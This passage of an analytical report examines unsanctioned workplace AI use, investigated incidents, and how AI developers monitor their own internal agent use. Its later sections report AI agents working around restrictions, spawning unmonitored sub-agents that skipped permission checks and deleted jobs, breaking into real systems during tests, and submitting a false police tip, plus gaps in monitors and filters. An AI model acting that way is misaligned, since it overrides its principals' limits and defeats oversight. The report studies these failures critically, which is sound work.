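These figures give only an upper limit on how much of this traffic is unsanctioned. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes the accounts as "generally managed by individuals rather than institutions", but some employers allow or pay for them, and other accounts belong to people with no employer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that earning money online was among the five most common kinds of work conversation in three of the four countries. It also found a work share of only 18.5 per cent in India,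 where its sample was younger and included more students, so the worldwide figure is a poor guide to any one country.

The figures of 27 and 30 per cent are also not upper limits on unsanctioned AI use in general, because the data exclude other companies' chatbots, people who use ChatGPT without logging in, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both figures are shares of messages, so they do not measure how many workers are involved. One person may send hundreds of messages in a week.

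### What the records miss and what they overcount

Verizon's account figures cover only company devices, so they leave out private phones and personal laptops. A company laptop on an unmanaged network may also be missing from the records if its traffic bypasses the company's proxy and it runs no monitoring software. Local models send no traffic through a proxy, so proxy records don't show their use.

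Programs that call a model directly don't go through a sign-in page, so a vendor cannot sort their connections by email address as it sorts chatbot users. Netskope found that 70 per cent of organisations had connections to the web address that software uses to reach OpenAI's models, and 30 per cent had connections to Anthropic's equivalent.

Some unrecorded use also makes the trend look better than it is. Nine in ten organisations in Netskope's data block at least one AI application, and the average organisation blocks ten. An employee who responds to a block by switching to a phone is no longer recorded as a personal-account user, although the use continues. Such switching could explain an unknown part of the fall from 78 to 47 per cent, and the figures alone do not show how much of the fall is due to approved tools.

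Many employers collect very little data on AI use. Half of the organisations in Netskope's report had no enforceable data protection policy for AI applications. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* cites IBM research from 2025 in which 63 per cent of organisations lacked governance policies to manage AI or detect unauthorised tools. The vendors' averages exclude companies that do not monitor AI at all. These companies may have more unsanctioned use, because nobody provides managed accounts, or less, because their staff use less AI.

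Weak monitoring also makes the figures on violations hard to interpret. The average organisation in Netskope's data recorded 223 AI-related violations a month, twice as many as a year earlier, while prompts rose sixfold. Recorded violations per prompt therefore fell by about two-thirds. Netskope attributes the gap to poor detection and believes violations rose by more than recorded. That is plausible, but the newer prompts may also have been harmless more often, or more of them may have gone to managed accounts, where the same material broke no rule.

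Telemetry can also overstate the unsanctioned use of AI for work. Someone who plans a holiday on a company laptop with a personal ChatGPT account counts towards Verizon's 67 per cent, even if they never use the account for work. About 70 per cent of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans have nothing to do with work, so this group could be large. But people probably do more work on an office laptop than on a phone, so the consumer figure cannot be used to correct Verizon's.

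### Comparison with the surveys

Surveys and telemetry agree most closely on which kinds of account people use. In the Melbourne survey, which ended in January 2025, 70 per cent of AI users worked with free public tools and 42 per cent with tools from their employer. In Netskope's records for late 2024, 78 per cent used personal accounts and 25 per cent used managed ones. Verizon's earlier figure for non-corporate accounts was 72 per cent. Free tools and personal accounts are not quite the same thing, but surveys and telemetry would be unlikely to give such similar results if most respondents were lying about the tools they use.

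Estimates of how many employees use AI at all vary more. In BlackFog's survey, 86 per cent of respondents reported weekly use, while LayerX saw 18 per cent of employees write prompts in a given week. LayerX misses phones and software outside the browser, but that is unlikely to explain a 68-point difference, so BlackFog's panel probably did attract keen users. The vendors' figures also differ from one another. Monthly use was 30 per cent of employees in LayerX's data and 15 per cent in Netskope's average organisation, both well below Verizon's 45 per cent for a shorter interval. Verizon counts access to an AI platform, which may include people who open a page and type nothing.

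Estimates of how common unsanctioned use is depend on which vendor's customers are measured. The 30 per cent of employees derived from Verizon's figures is within Lenovo's range of 20 to 33 per cent and close to the Melbourne survey's 32 per cent. Netskope's worldwide figures give only 7 per cent (47 per cent of the 15 per cent who use AI in a month). Surveys should produce higher numbers than telemetry because they include private phones, and the Melbourne question covered anyone who had ever broken the rules. Even so, the match with Verizon is weak confirmation, since the figure from Netskope's customers is about a quarter as large.

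## Incidents that were investigated

Surveys and network records show how common unsanctioned AI use is, but rarely show its consequences. Investigators can learn more because they interview staff, ask for files and read the finished work. Excluding incidents at AI developers, six cases between 2023 and 2026 have official findings or a public account from the organisation concerned. Errors in a document exposed three, automatic alerts exposed two, and the sixth involved a break-in by hackers.

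The Samsung case is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2023, engineers in the company's chip division pasted confidential source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT within weeks of getting permission to use it. Samsung then banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices.

### Errors in finished documents

The most thorough investigation concerned a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia. Around September 2023, the worker used ChatGPT to help draft a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) found that the worker's report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed how well the parents supported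 the child's development.

A team manager approved the report. About a week after the report went to the court, a lawyer for the department read it on the day of another hearing and noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

The department had no specific rule about chatbots at the time and did not block them, but it argued that the worker had breached its general policy on acceptable use of technology. The Commissioner's office replied that staff could not be expected to work out from general policies whether they could use ChatGPT. The department issued its first guidance on generative AI on 25 October 2023, after the worker had written the report. Colleagues on the team said they had known for three or four months that the worker was using ChatGPT, and the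 worker had shown some of them how to do it.

The department's logs showed which staff had visited the ChatGPT website on its devices, but not what they had typed. The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. A transcript would have settled the question in minutes, but without one the investigators had to rely on inference. Names appeared throughout the passages that looked AI-written, and removing and restoring them all would have used up the time the worker was trying to save. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names when demonstrating the tool. The investigators concluded, convincingly, that the denial was probably untrue.

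The department then looked for other cases. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, such as American spelling, very polished language and overly positive descriptions of families. The reviewers sometimes disagreed because the unit's work had other weaknesses, which they could not always tell apart from ChatGPT's mistakes. The figure of 100 may therefore be too high, but it may also be too low, since a careful user would have edited out the signs.

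A wider search of the logs found that nearly 900 employees, almost 13 per cent of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed them to ask for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten people replied.

The Commissioner's office ordered the department to forbid child protection staff to use such tools, to block 15 of them by name and to look regularly for new ones. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026, and the department had to report four times on how well the measures worked. The order exempted AI features in common search engines.

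In the United States, two federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, references to people not involved in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants.

In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research on a securities case. Judge Julien Neals (2025) wrote to the courts' administrators that his chambers prohibited this, but that he had told staff only verbally. The intern's law school also prohibited it. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order from public court documents. Judge Henry Wingate (2025) mentions no rule against this in his letter, so the clerk may not have broken one.

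The errors in the Mississippi order came to light within days, but the reason for them took three months to emerge. Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them. Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) reports that he also refused a request from the state attorney general's office to restore the flawed order to the public docket. He acknowledged the use of AI in October, after Senate Judiciary Committee chair Charles Grassley wrote to ask about it. In New Jersey, Neals mentioned only a draft issued by mistake in his final opinion's footnote about the withdrawn ruling.

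Both judges said that no confidential information had gone into the AI tools. Neals's assurance is stronger because the intern had no access to such information. Wingate wrote only that the clerk did not enter any, and the Victorian investigators had good reason to reject that kind of statement. Neither letter mentions a record of the chatbot conversations.

Both judges also wrote that their staff had published an early draft before the usual reviews. They described this in partly identical sentences, in letters dated a day apart, so the letters are not fully independent accounts. Neals has since put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now requires a second clerk to check every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. This should catch invented citations from either a chatbot or a clerk, but it would not reveal the use of AI.

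The federal courts had no common guidance on staff use of AI until 31 July 2025, after both rulings. The interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described to the committee, allows experiments with AI and recommends that users check everything it produces. It leaves users to consider whether to disclose their use, and encourages individual courts to define which tasks staff may use locally approved tools for. Such rules are hard to make precise. Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools, in which AI features are now unavoidable.

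### Automatic alerts

Monitoring software detected the clearest case of forbidden use. In March 2025, a contractor at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, downloaded a spreadsheet of applicants to a housing programme for flood victims and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the file had more than 12,000 rows and included names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. Butcher (2026) reports in *New details emerge on RA data breach* that an agency official told a parliamentary hearing the contractor had broken government IT policies.

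The agency's internal monitoring detected the file, but the agency still had to find out what it contained. Because the contractor had used a personal account, the agency had to ask the contractor for the file, and at first received the wrong files. It then hired forensic specialists, who found that the file contained personal information about 2,031 people. The responsible minister was not formally told until 7 July. The agency notified the people affected in October, about seven months after the upload, and the minister called the delay unsatisfactory.

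The agency has found no evidence that anyone else obtained the data. This is only partly reassuring, because the state's cyber security office was searching the internet and the dark web, where it could find the data only if someone had posted it.

In *Data breach analyses reveals no shared files* (Mumford, 2025), the same official says the agency's first fixes were to stop staff from downloading this kind of information from the programme's database, give them more training and introduce measures against uploading personal information to outside AI tools. After an independent review, the agency also set up a dedicated privacy function and limited manual downloads from other core systems. The limits on downloads are probably the most useful of these changes. They work whether a worker plans to take the file to ChatGPT, another chatbot or a private email account, so the agency does not have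 to keep up with every new AI product.

A case at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US government networks, also involved security alerts, but the user had permission to use the tool. In January 2026, Politico reported that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The officials said the department blocked ChatGPT for most staff, that Gottumukkala had asked for an exception, and that security sensors had raised several alerts in the first week of August 2025.

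CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had an exception to use ChatGPT and called the use "short-term and limited". It said he last used it in mid-July, which is hard to reconcile with alerts in August. The account of the documents and the alerts depends on anonymous officials.

If that account is right, the employer had approved the person's use of the tool, but probably not with those documents. The department also had a safer tool, its own chatbot DHSChat, which keeps staff prompts inside federal networks.

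In February, Grassley (2026) asked CISA for the uploaded documents, the records behind the approval and the findings of the department's internal review. He also asked whether anyone had tried to have OpenAI remove the files. Later that month the department moved Gottumukkala to another post, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The move followed several other controversies, including a dispute over a polygraph test, so there is no good reason to attribute it to the ChatGPT uploads. CISA continued to block ChatGPT by default.

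### A break-in through an outside AI tool

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, traced a breach of its systems to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used (Vercel, 2026). Hackers broke into Context.ai and from there took over the employee's Google Workspace account, which held the employee's company email and files. They then used that account to get further into Vercel, so the breach did not depend on anyone pasting data into a chatbot.

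According to a timeline from the security company Trend Micro, the hackers had stolen an OAuth token, which lets one service access an account at another without the password. They used it in about March 2026, then reached Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables. Developers often keep passwords and keys for other services in these settings, so one employee's AI tool put many other companies at risk.

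How the breach came to light is less clear. Trend Micro's timeline includes one customer's report that OpenAI had warned on 10 April of a leaked key, nine days before Vercel published its bulletin. If the report is accurate and the key came from this breach, OpenAI had noticed a sign of the breach by then. There is also a claim that hackers offered Vercel's data for sale, which Trend Micro treats as unverified.

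It is also unclear whether Vercel had approved Context.ai, so this may not be a case of unsanctioned use. Approval alone would have made no difference, because a stolen key to an approved tool gives the same access to the account. A security review might have helped if it had led Vercel to refuse the connection or limit the tool's access. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of giving outside tools lasting access to company accounts than of the danger of breaking rules.

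### How the cases came to light

| Case | Tool | Forbidden? | What exposed it | Known records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian child protection | ChatGPT | No specific rule | A lawyer noticed odd language | Visits to the website |
| New Jersey court | ChatGPT | Yes, but only verbally | Defence lawyers found errors | The flawed opinion |
| Mississippi court | Perplexity | No known rule | Defendants' lawyers found errors | The flawed order |
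| New South Wales agency | ChatGPT, personal account | Yes | Internal monitoring | An alert, and later the contractor's copy of the file |
| CISA | ChatGPT, public version | No, allowed by exception | Automatic alerts, according to unnamed officials | The alerts |
| Vercel | Context.ai | Unclear | A break-in | The hackers' route through the tool |

Only two of the six cases clearly involved someone breaking a rule about AI, and one of those rules was unwritten. This fits the Cybernews survey, in which most people who used unapproved tools knew of no strict ban. A clear written rule might have prevented some of the incidents, though such a rule evidently did not stop the contractor in New South Wales.

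As far as is known, none of the organisations had a transcript of its worker's exchange with the AI tool. The investigators therefore relied on the workers' own accounts, which were wrong or incomplete in at least two cases. Logging was the missing part of oversight. In New South Wales, monitoring worked and people were available to review what it found, but they had very little to review.

Errors in the work are an unreliable way to discover AI use. All three documents with visible errors went to a court, where lawyers had a professional duty to read them closely and often a reason to look for mistakes. Other documents, such as marketing plans, are rarely checked so closely. The organisations' own reviews did not catch the errors, because the Victorian manager approved the report and both judges' staff skipped the review. Relying on errors also misses any AI use that leaves none in the finished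 work. If the Mississippi clerk had corrected the order before it was published, nobody would have had a reason to ask about Perplexity.

Alerts can reveal AI use before it does visible harm, but they miss anything done on a private phone. Outsiders, such as the newspaper in the Deloitte case, can question work done on any device, but only if that work reaches them.

Harmless use and unnoticed harm rarely lead to an investigation, so a collection of cases cannot show how often unsanctioned AI use goes wrong. The true rate could be lower than the headlines suggest, because millions of people may be using these tools without incident, or higher, because most documents never get the scrutiny that a court filing does.

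The Victorian review comes closest to filling this gap, since it covered every case the unit had handled in a year, whether or not anyone had complained. The reviewers found other cases with signs of ChatGPT use, but in none was the effect on the risk assessment as serious as in the original report. This suggests that dangerous errors were uncommon even in a unit with known problems, although the reviewers could not reliably tell which documents ChatGPT had helped to write. There is much less evidence about the nearly 900 staff who visited the website. The ten who answered the email mentioned tasks such as translation and writing an Outlook macro, but people who had pasted in case notes had little reason to reply.

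The selection also favours public bodies, which account for five of the six cases. The New South Wales agency had to report its breach to the state's privacy commissioner, and judges and agency heads answer to legislators. A private company that discovers a similar upload can often deal with it without making it public. Even the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts did not nationally track judges' actions over AI use in lawyers' filings, and knew of them only anecdotally.

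### IBM's breach studies

IBM's annual studies of data breach costs cover many more organisations than the published investigations do. The 2025 edition found that one in five breached organisations had an incident involving unsanctioned AI. Breaches cost about $670,000 more on average at organisations with high use of unsanctioned AI than at those with little or none.

This difference is a correlation, and organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI may differ from the rest in other ways that make breaches expensive. Size is an obvious candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach costs $5 million at a large organisation and $3 million at a small one, and that AI makes no difference to either figure. If two-thirds of the organisations with high use are large, but only one-third of those with low use, the averages are:

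high use: ⅔ × $5m + ⅓ × $3m ≈ $4.33m

low use: ⅓ × $5m + ⅔ × $3m ≈ $3.67m

The gap of about $670,000 in breach costs could exist even if unsanctioned AI added nothing to them. Weak security could explain it, because an employer that does not control its software or limit access to its data will probably have more unapproved AI tools, and it will also lose more when hackers get in.

The causation may even be reversed, because expensive breaches usually lead to thorough investigations, which are more likely to turn up AI tools that nobody knew about. Organisations with less expensive breaches may have just as many such tools and never look for them.

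Unapproved AI could still cause some of the gap in breach costs. In New South Wales, the use of a personal account led to months of forensic work that a company account with readable logs would probably have shortened. To estimate this effect, researchers would have to compare breaches at organisations of similar size, industry and security, or follow the same organisations as their unsanctioned use rose or fell. Until then, an employer should not expect to save $670,000 on its next breach by getting rid of unapproved AI.

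The studies also cannot show whether unsanctioned AI makes a breach more likely, because they include only organisations that had one. The 2026 edition, which covers 602 breaches, has the same limitation. Finding out would require the same information about organisations that had no breach.

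## What AI developers report about monitoring their own AI use

AI developers have published more than most employers about how they monitor their own use of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released figures on how much of this use they monitor, and Anthropic has also described several failures in detail. Nearly everything they have published concerns approved use, with very little about staff who break the rules.

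### Why internal use carries more risk

Staff at an AI developer usually work with a new model before anyone else does. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model when its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, to its own staff first, as it had with its other leading models. Some models stay internal for longer. In an April risk update, Anthropic described heavy internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not made generally available. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had a stronger internal model, known only as Model 2, which it did not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests.

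The models that staff use may also have fewer safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which is open to the public, and the invitation-only Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that the public version has more filters to block dangerous requests.

Claude writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's production systems, so a bad change can affect how the company trains, tests or secures its next model. Anthropic's main concern is misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways its developer would object to. According to the February report, a substantial part of the catastrophic risk from sabotage by a model will probably come from use inside Anthropic, because models first get powerful tools there and could reach the most computing power. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026),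 Anthropic argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

Other developers face the same problem. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's 99.9 per cent counts

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, did the monitoring by reading everything the coding agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. The system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1 per cent, came mainly from "bespoke or local setups". OpenAI said it was working to close that gap.

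This percentage covers only coding traffic, so it excludes a researcher who asks a chatbot to criticise an experiment or a manager who uses one to draft a memo. It also measures traffic rather than people, so a single employee with an unusual setup may barely affect it.

OpenAI can measure its total internal AI use better than most employers can, because its own servers process requests to its models. These include requests an employee sends through a home-made program, even if the monitor never processes them. But the servers have no record of questions that staff put to another company's chatbot or to an open model on their own laptops, so this use is probably missing from both the monitored count and the total.

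The unmonitored 0.1 per cent of traffic is also unlikely to resemble the rest. People tend to build their own setups when the standard tools don't do what they need, so it may include some of the company's more unusual experiments.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), a later outside estimate by METR put coverage at roughly 75 to 94 per cent of internal agentic traffic, for the system as it existed up to 21 July 2026. This lower figure need not contradict OpenAI's, because it is a share of a different total and agents do more than write code.

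Reading nearly all the traffic is useful only if the monitor detects bad behaviour. OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with behaviour they had not reported. Matching employees' reports is a fairly easy test, since employees report only what they notice. Most of what the monitor found was overeagerness, with agents working around restrictions to finish a user's task. OpenAI had not found any sabotage.

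### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic's February report describes a less complete system in more detail. It covers Claude Code, the coding agent that much of the company uses. For more than 90 per cent of employees, a second model checked at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands. Each check also included the agent's earlier actions in the same task, so the monitoring covered more than a tenth of the total. Anthropic calls this offline monitoring, meaning that it happens after the agent has acted and cannot prevent those actions.

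The monitor raised around 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a tool summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

The other employees, a fairly small minority, had opted out. Some of them used Claude Code on customers' data, and the monitor did not yet have strong enough privacy protections for that data. The exemption is reasonable, but it means some of the least monitored work involved some of the most sensitive information. Anthropic also acknowledged that its automatic monitors did not cover every place where staff used its models.

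In tests, the monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks and between 98 and 100 per cent of those in two smaller sets from outside researchers. However, Anthropic tested only the first step, not the model that removed false alarms. If that model wrongly discarded a flag, the researcher might never have heard of it, so the share of attacks a person would have noticed could be well below 91 per cent.

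Staff were a weak check on what their agents did. Most users let Claude Code change code without asking for approval. When it asked before running a command, they had little reason to be careful, because almost none of the commands were malicious. A person had to review code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, but research code often stays outside the main codebase.

By August, Anthropic was checking more of its own AI use. ai.rud.is reports that one monitor checked all output from common agent software that came after lengthy reasoning by the model. A stronger monitor, which also checked the prompts, sampled a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents. Each sample included a good deal of context, so this monitor covered about half of all the text that agent software processed. Coverage was much lower outside the common tools. Researchers read about 50 cases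 a week, up from 20, although staff were probably using agents far more by then.

| Developer and date | Share checked | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 99.9% | Internal coding traffic |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 90% | Employees whose Claude Code use the monitor sampled |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | At least 10% | Those employees' code edits and commands |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | All | Output after long reasoning, common agent software |
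| Anthropic, August 2026 | 25% | Consequential actions by common coding agents |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 0.2% or less | Most other internal traffic |

These figures suggest that both companies monitor their standard coding tools much more closely than the rest. They do not show that OpenAI's monitoring is ten times as good as Anthropic's was in February, because the totals differ and neither company has published a test of its whole system. The public version of the August report leaves out the system's specific weaknesses. A METR employee who spent three weeks looking for such weaknesses in February and March found several, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

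On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of agent use with its leading models, but it did not give a percentage.

### An agent that left no record

In a case from the August report, as ai.rud.is recounts it, Anthropic was not logging one employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. The monitor did not cover these agents either. People found out about them because one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

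Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. It cannot confirm this, because it has no record of what the agent was doing. The Victorian child protection investigators had the same difficulty when a worker denied entering names into ChatGPT, but they could question the worker.

This account contains no evidence that the employee broke a rule, so the use appears to have been approved but unmonitored. The incident is also better evidence of the danger than any coverage figure, because the unlogged use was on a system where mistakes were especially serious. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. At the time of the report, though, offline monitoring did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

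The company also said in its August announcement that it was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". This is a sensible priority because an employee who starts an agent with old settings may not know the protections are missing, and a reminder in the staff handbook would do little to help.

### Eleven months without the biological weapons filters

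The largest gap Anthropic has disclosed involved contractors. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers, programs that recognise and block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 these classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where outside workers talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic now says many of the vendors did not screen people well enough.

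A single setting, which Anthropic had meant only for internal use, caused the gap. It switched off both the blocking and the flagging, so the system kept no list of the exchanges that the classifiers would have stopped and sent none of them for review. If only the blocking had failed, many flags would soon have shown that something was wrong, but without them the platforms looked as if nobody had asked anything dangerous.

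The conversations themselves were still in storage, so Anthropic could go back to them. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had typed during those months for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the developer can fix the problem.
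- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, and Anthropic could reach it only because it had kept the conversations. But the conclusion depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 detected dangerous material, and staff read fewer than one in ten of the conversations the model flagged.

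The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which listed manual vetting of people exempt from the classifiers among its safeguards. At the time, some 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not vetted were effectively exempt. The company has since acknowledged that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The oversight thus failed at the first step, the inventory of systems to monitor, and the lack of flags then hid the mistake. Anthropic has raised its February rating of this risk from very low to low. It also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which seems right, since a check of known systems would not have found this one.

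### Incidents that Anthropic found late

Anthropic also kept records of its safety evaluations, in which it or a partner tests what a model can do, but it did not review enough of them. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but they had internet access by mistake in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

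Anthropic found its three incidents because a competitor, OpenAI, disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. The earliest incident had happened in April. The letter argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

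Later events support that criticism. The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Anthropic found that batch in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The February risk report, which focused on Opus 4.6, therefore could not account for the incident.

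In August, Anthropic argued in part that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misaligned model. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this because the company overlooked the break-ins until it went back through its records. The objection is strong but not conclusive. Anthropic monitored everyday coding more thoroughly than it reviewed evaluations, and a small sample could easily miss three incidents among 141,000 transcripts, while frequent misbehavior would be easier to catch.

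Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors the company's own evaluations as they run. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, in everyday internal use as well as in tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around the sites' restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to press reports, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but cut off live web access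 for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic was searching its records much harder by the autumn than in the spring. The growing list of incidents may therefore reflect better monitoring, and it does not show that Claude was behaving worse.

### METR's judgement

In August Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. In October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave the same rating as a best guess for July. The researchers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect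 a higher risk.

They also concluded, from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published coverage figures therefore probably make the monitoring look somewhat better than it is. If METR is right about why the risk was low, monitoring will also have to improve as the models do, because the models' limitations will offer less and less protection.

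Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. Because Anthropic had that power, the review's criticism is more convincing than praise would have been.

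Anthropic also checked the report in a more unusual way, by giving Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. According to The Next Web, Claude described the section on misalignment as largely faithful but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for entirely removing one of the most informative incidents. The company called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. Claude is hardly an independent judge of Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of these reports, had not done so.

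Anthropic looks worse than its competitors in much of this evidence partly because it has disclosed more. The Next Web found no rival that had disclosed anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Other developers may have avoided such failures, or they may not have looked for them.

### Staff who break the rules

The clearest published case of rule-breaking also involved contractors. In April 2026 someone outside the company told Anthropic that a few workers at its data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to its models. They had exploited a flaw in one of the platforms and were using the models for things other than their assigned work. The access was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological weapons filters. Anthropic shut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that nobody had taken the models themselves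 or seen customers' data.

This is almost the reverse of ordinary shadow AI, since the workers misused their client's own models rather than bringing in an outside tool. But Anthropic had the same trouble noticing it, and relied on a tip to find out before responding quickly.

Much less is public about how AI developers monitor their employees. Anthropic wrote in its February report that employees' devices run only software the company has approved in advance, and that its security team monitors those devices for signs of outside attackers and malicious insiders. The software restriction should keep most unapproved agents off work laptops, but neither control would reveal a question that an employee typed into an AI tool on a personal phone. There appear to be no published figures on how often such controls block an AI tool, or on how many employees at any AI developer use one without approval.

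The employees who opted out of monitoring had permission to do so, and OpenAI has not suggested that anyone with a bespoke setup was breaking a rule. Counts of either group therefore can't replace the missing figures on unsanctioned use. Developers write these reports mainly to assess what their own models might do, so the reports largely leave out cases such as an employee asking an unapproved chatbot for help with a bug. Staff at AI companies may break rules on AI use less often than other office workers because they have excellent approved tools, or more often because they know how to build their own.

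## Outside models and paid raters in AI development

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor what their staff do with the companies' own models. This monitoring misses engineers who write code with a competitor's model. It also misses people paid to rate the model's answers who ask a chatbot to do the rating. Journalists have reported engineers coding with competitors' models at several large AI companies, but there is much less evidence about raters.

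### Coding with a competitor's model

Until January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote code with Anthropic's Claude through Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers. Anthropic then cut off their access. In a message to staff reported by VentureBeat, xAI co-founder Tony Wu said that, according to Cursor, the cutoff was a policy Anthropic was enforcing "for all its major competitors". Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes Wu as expecting "a hit on productivity" but also a push to build xAI's own coding models. Wu doesn't reprimand anyone in the published parts of the message, so xAI's management seems to have at least tolerated the use of Claude.

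The prohibition came from Anthropic, whose commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product or train competing models. xAI apparently did both. Six people involved in the work told The Information, a technology news site, that xAI kept trying to use Anthropic's technology after the cut-off. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI had spent months training its coding model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. After January its engineers reached Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary service, Blackbox AI. Personal accounts ordinarily hide shadow AI use from the employer, but here they hid it from Anthropic, and the engineers' managers may well have known about it.

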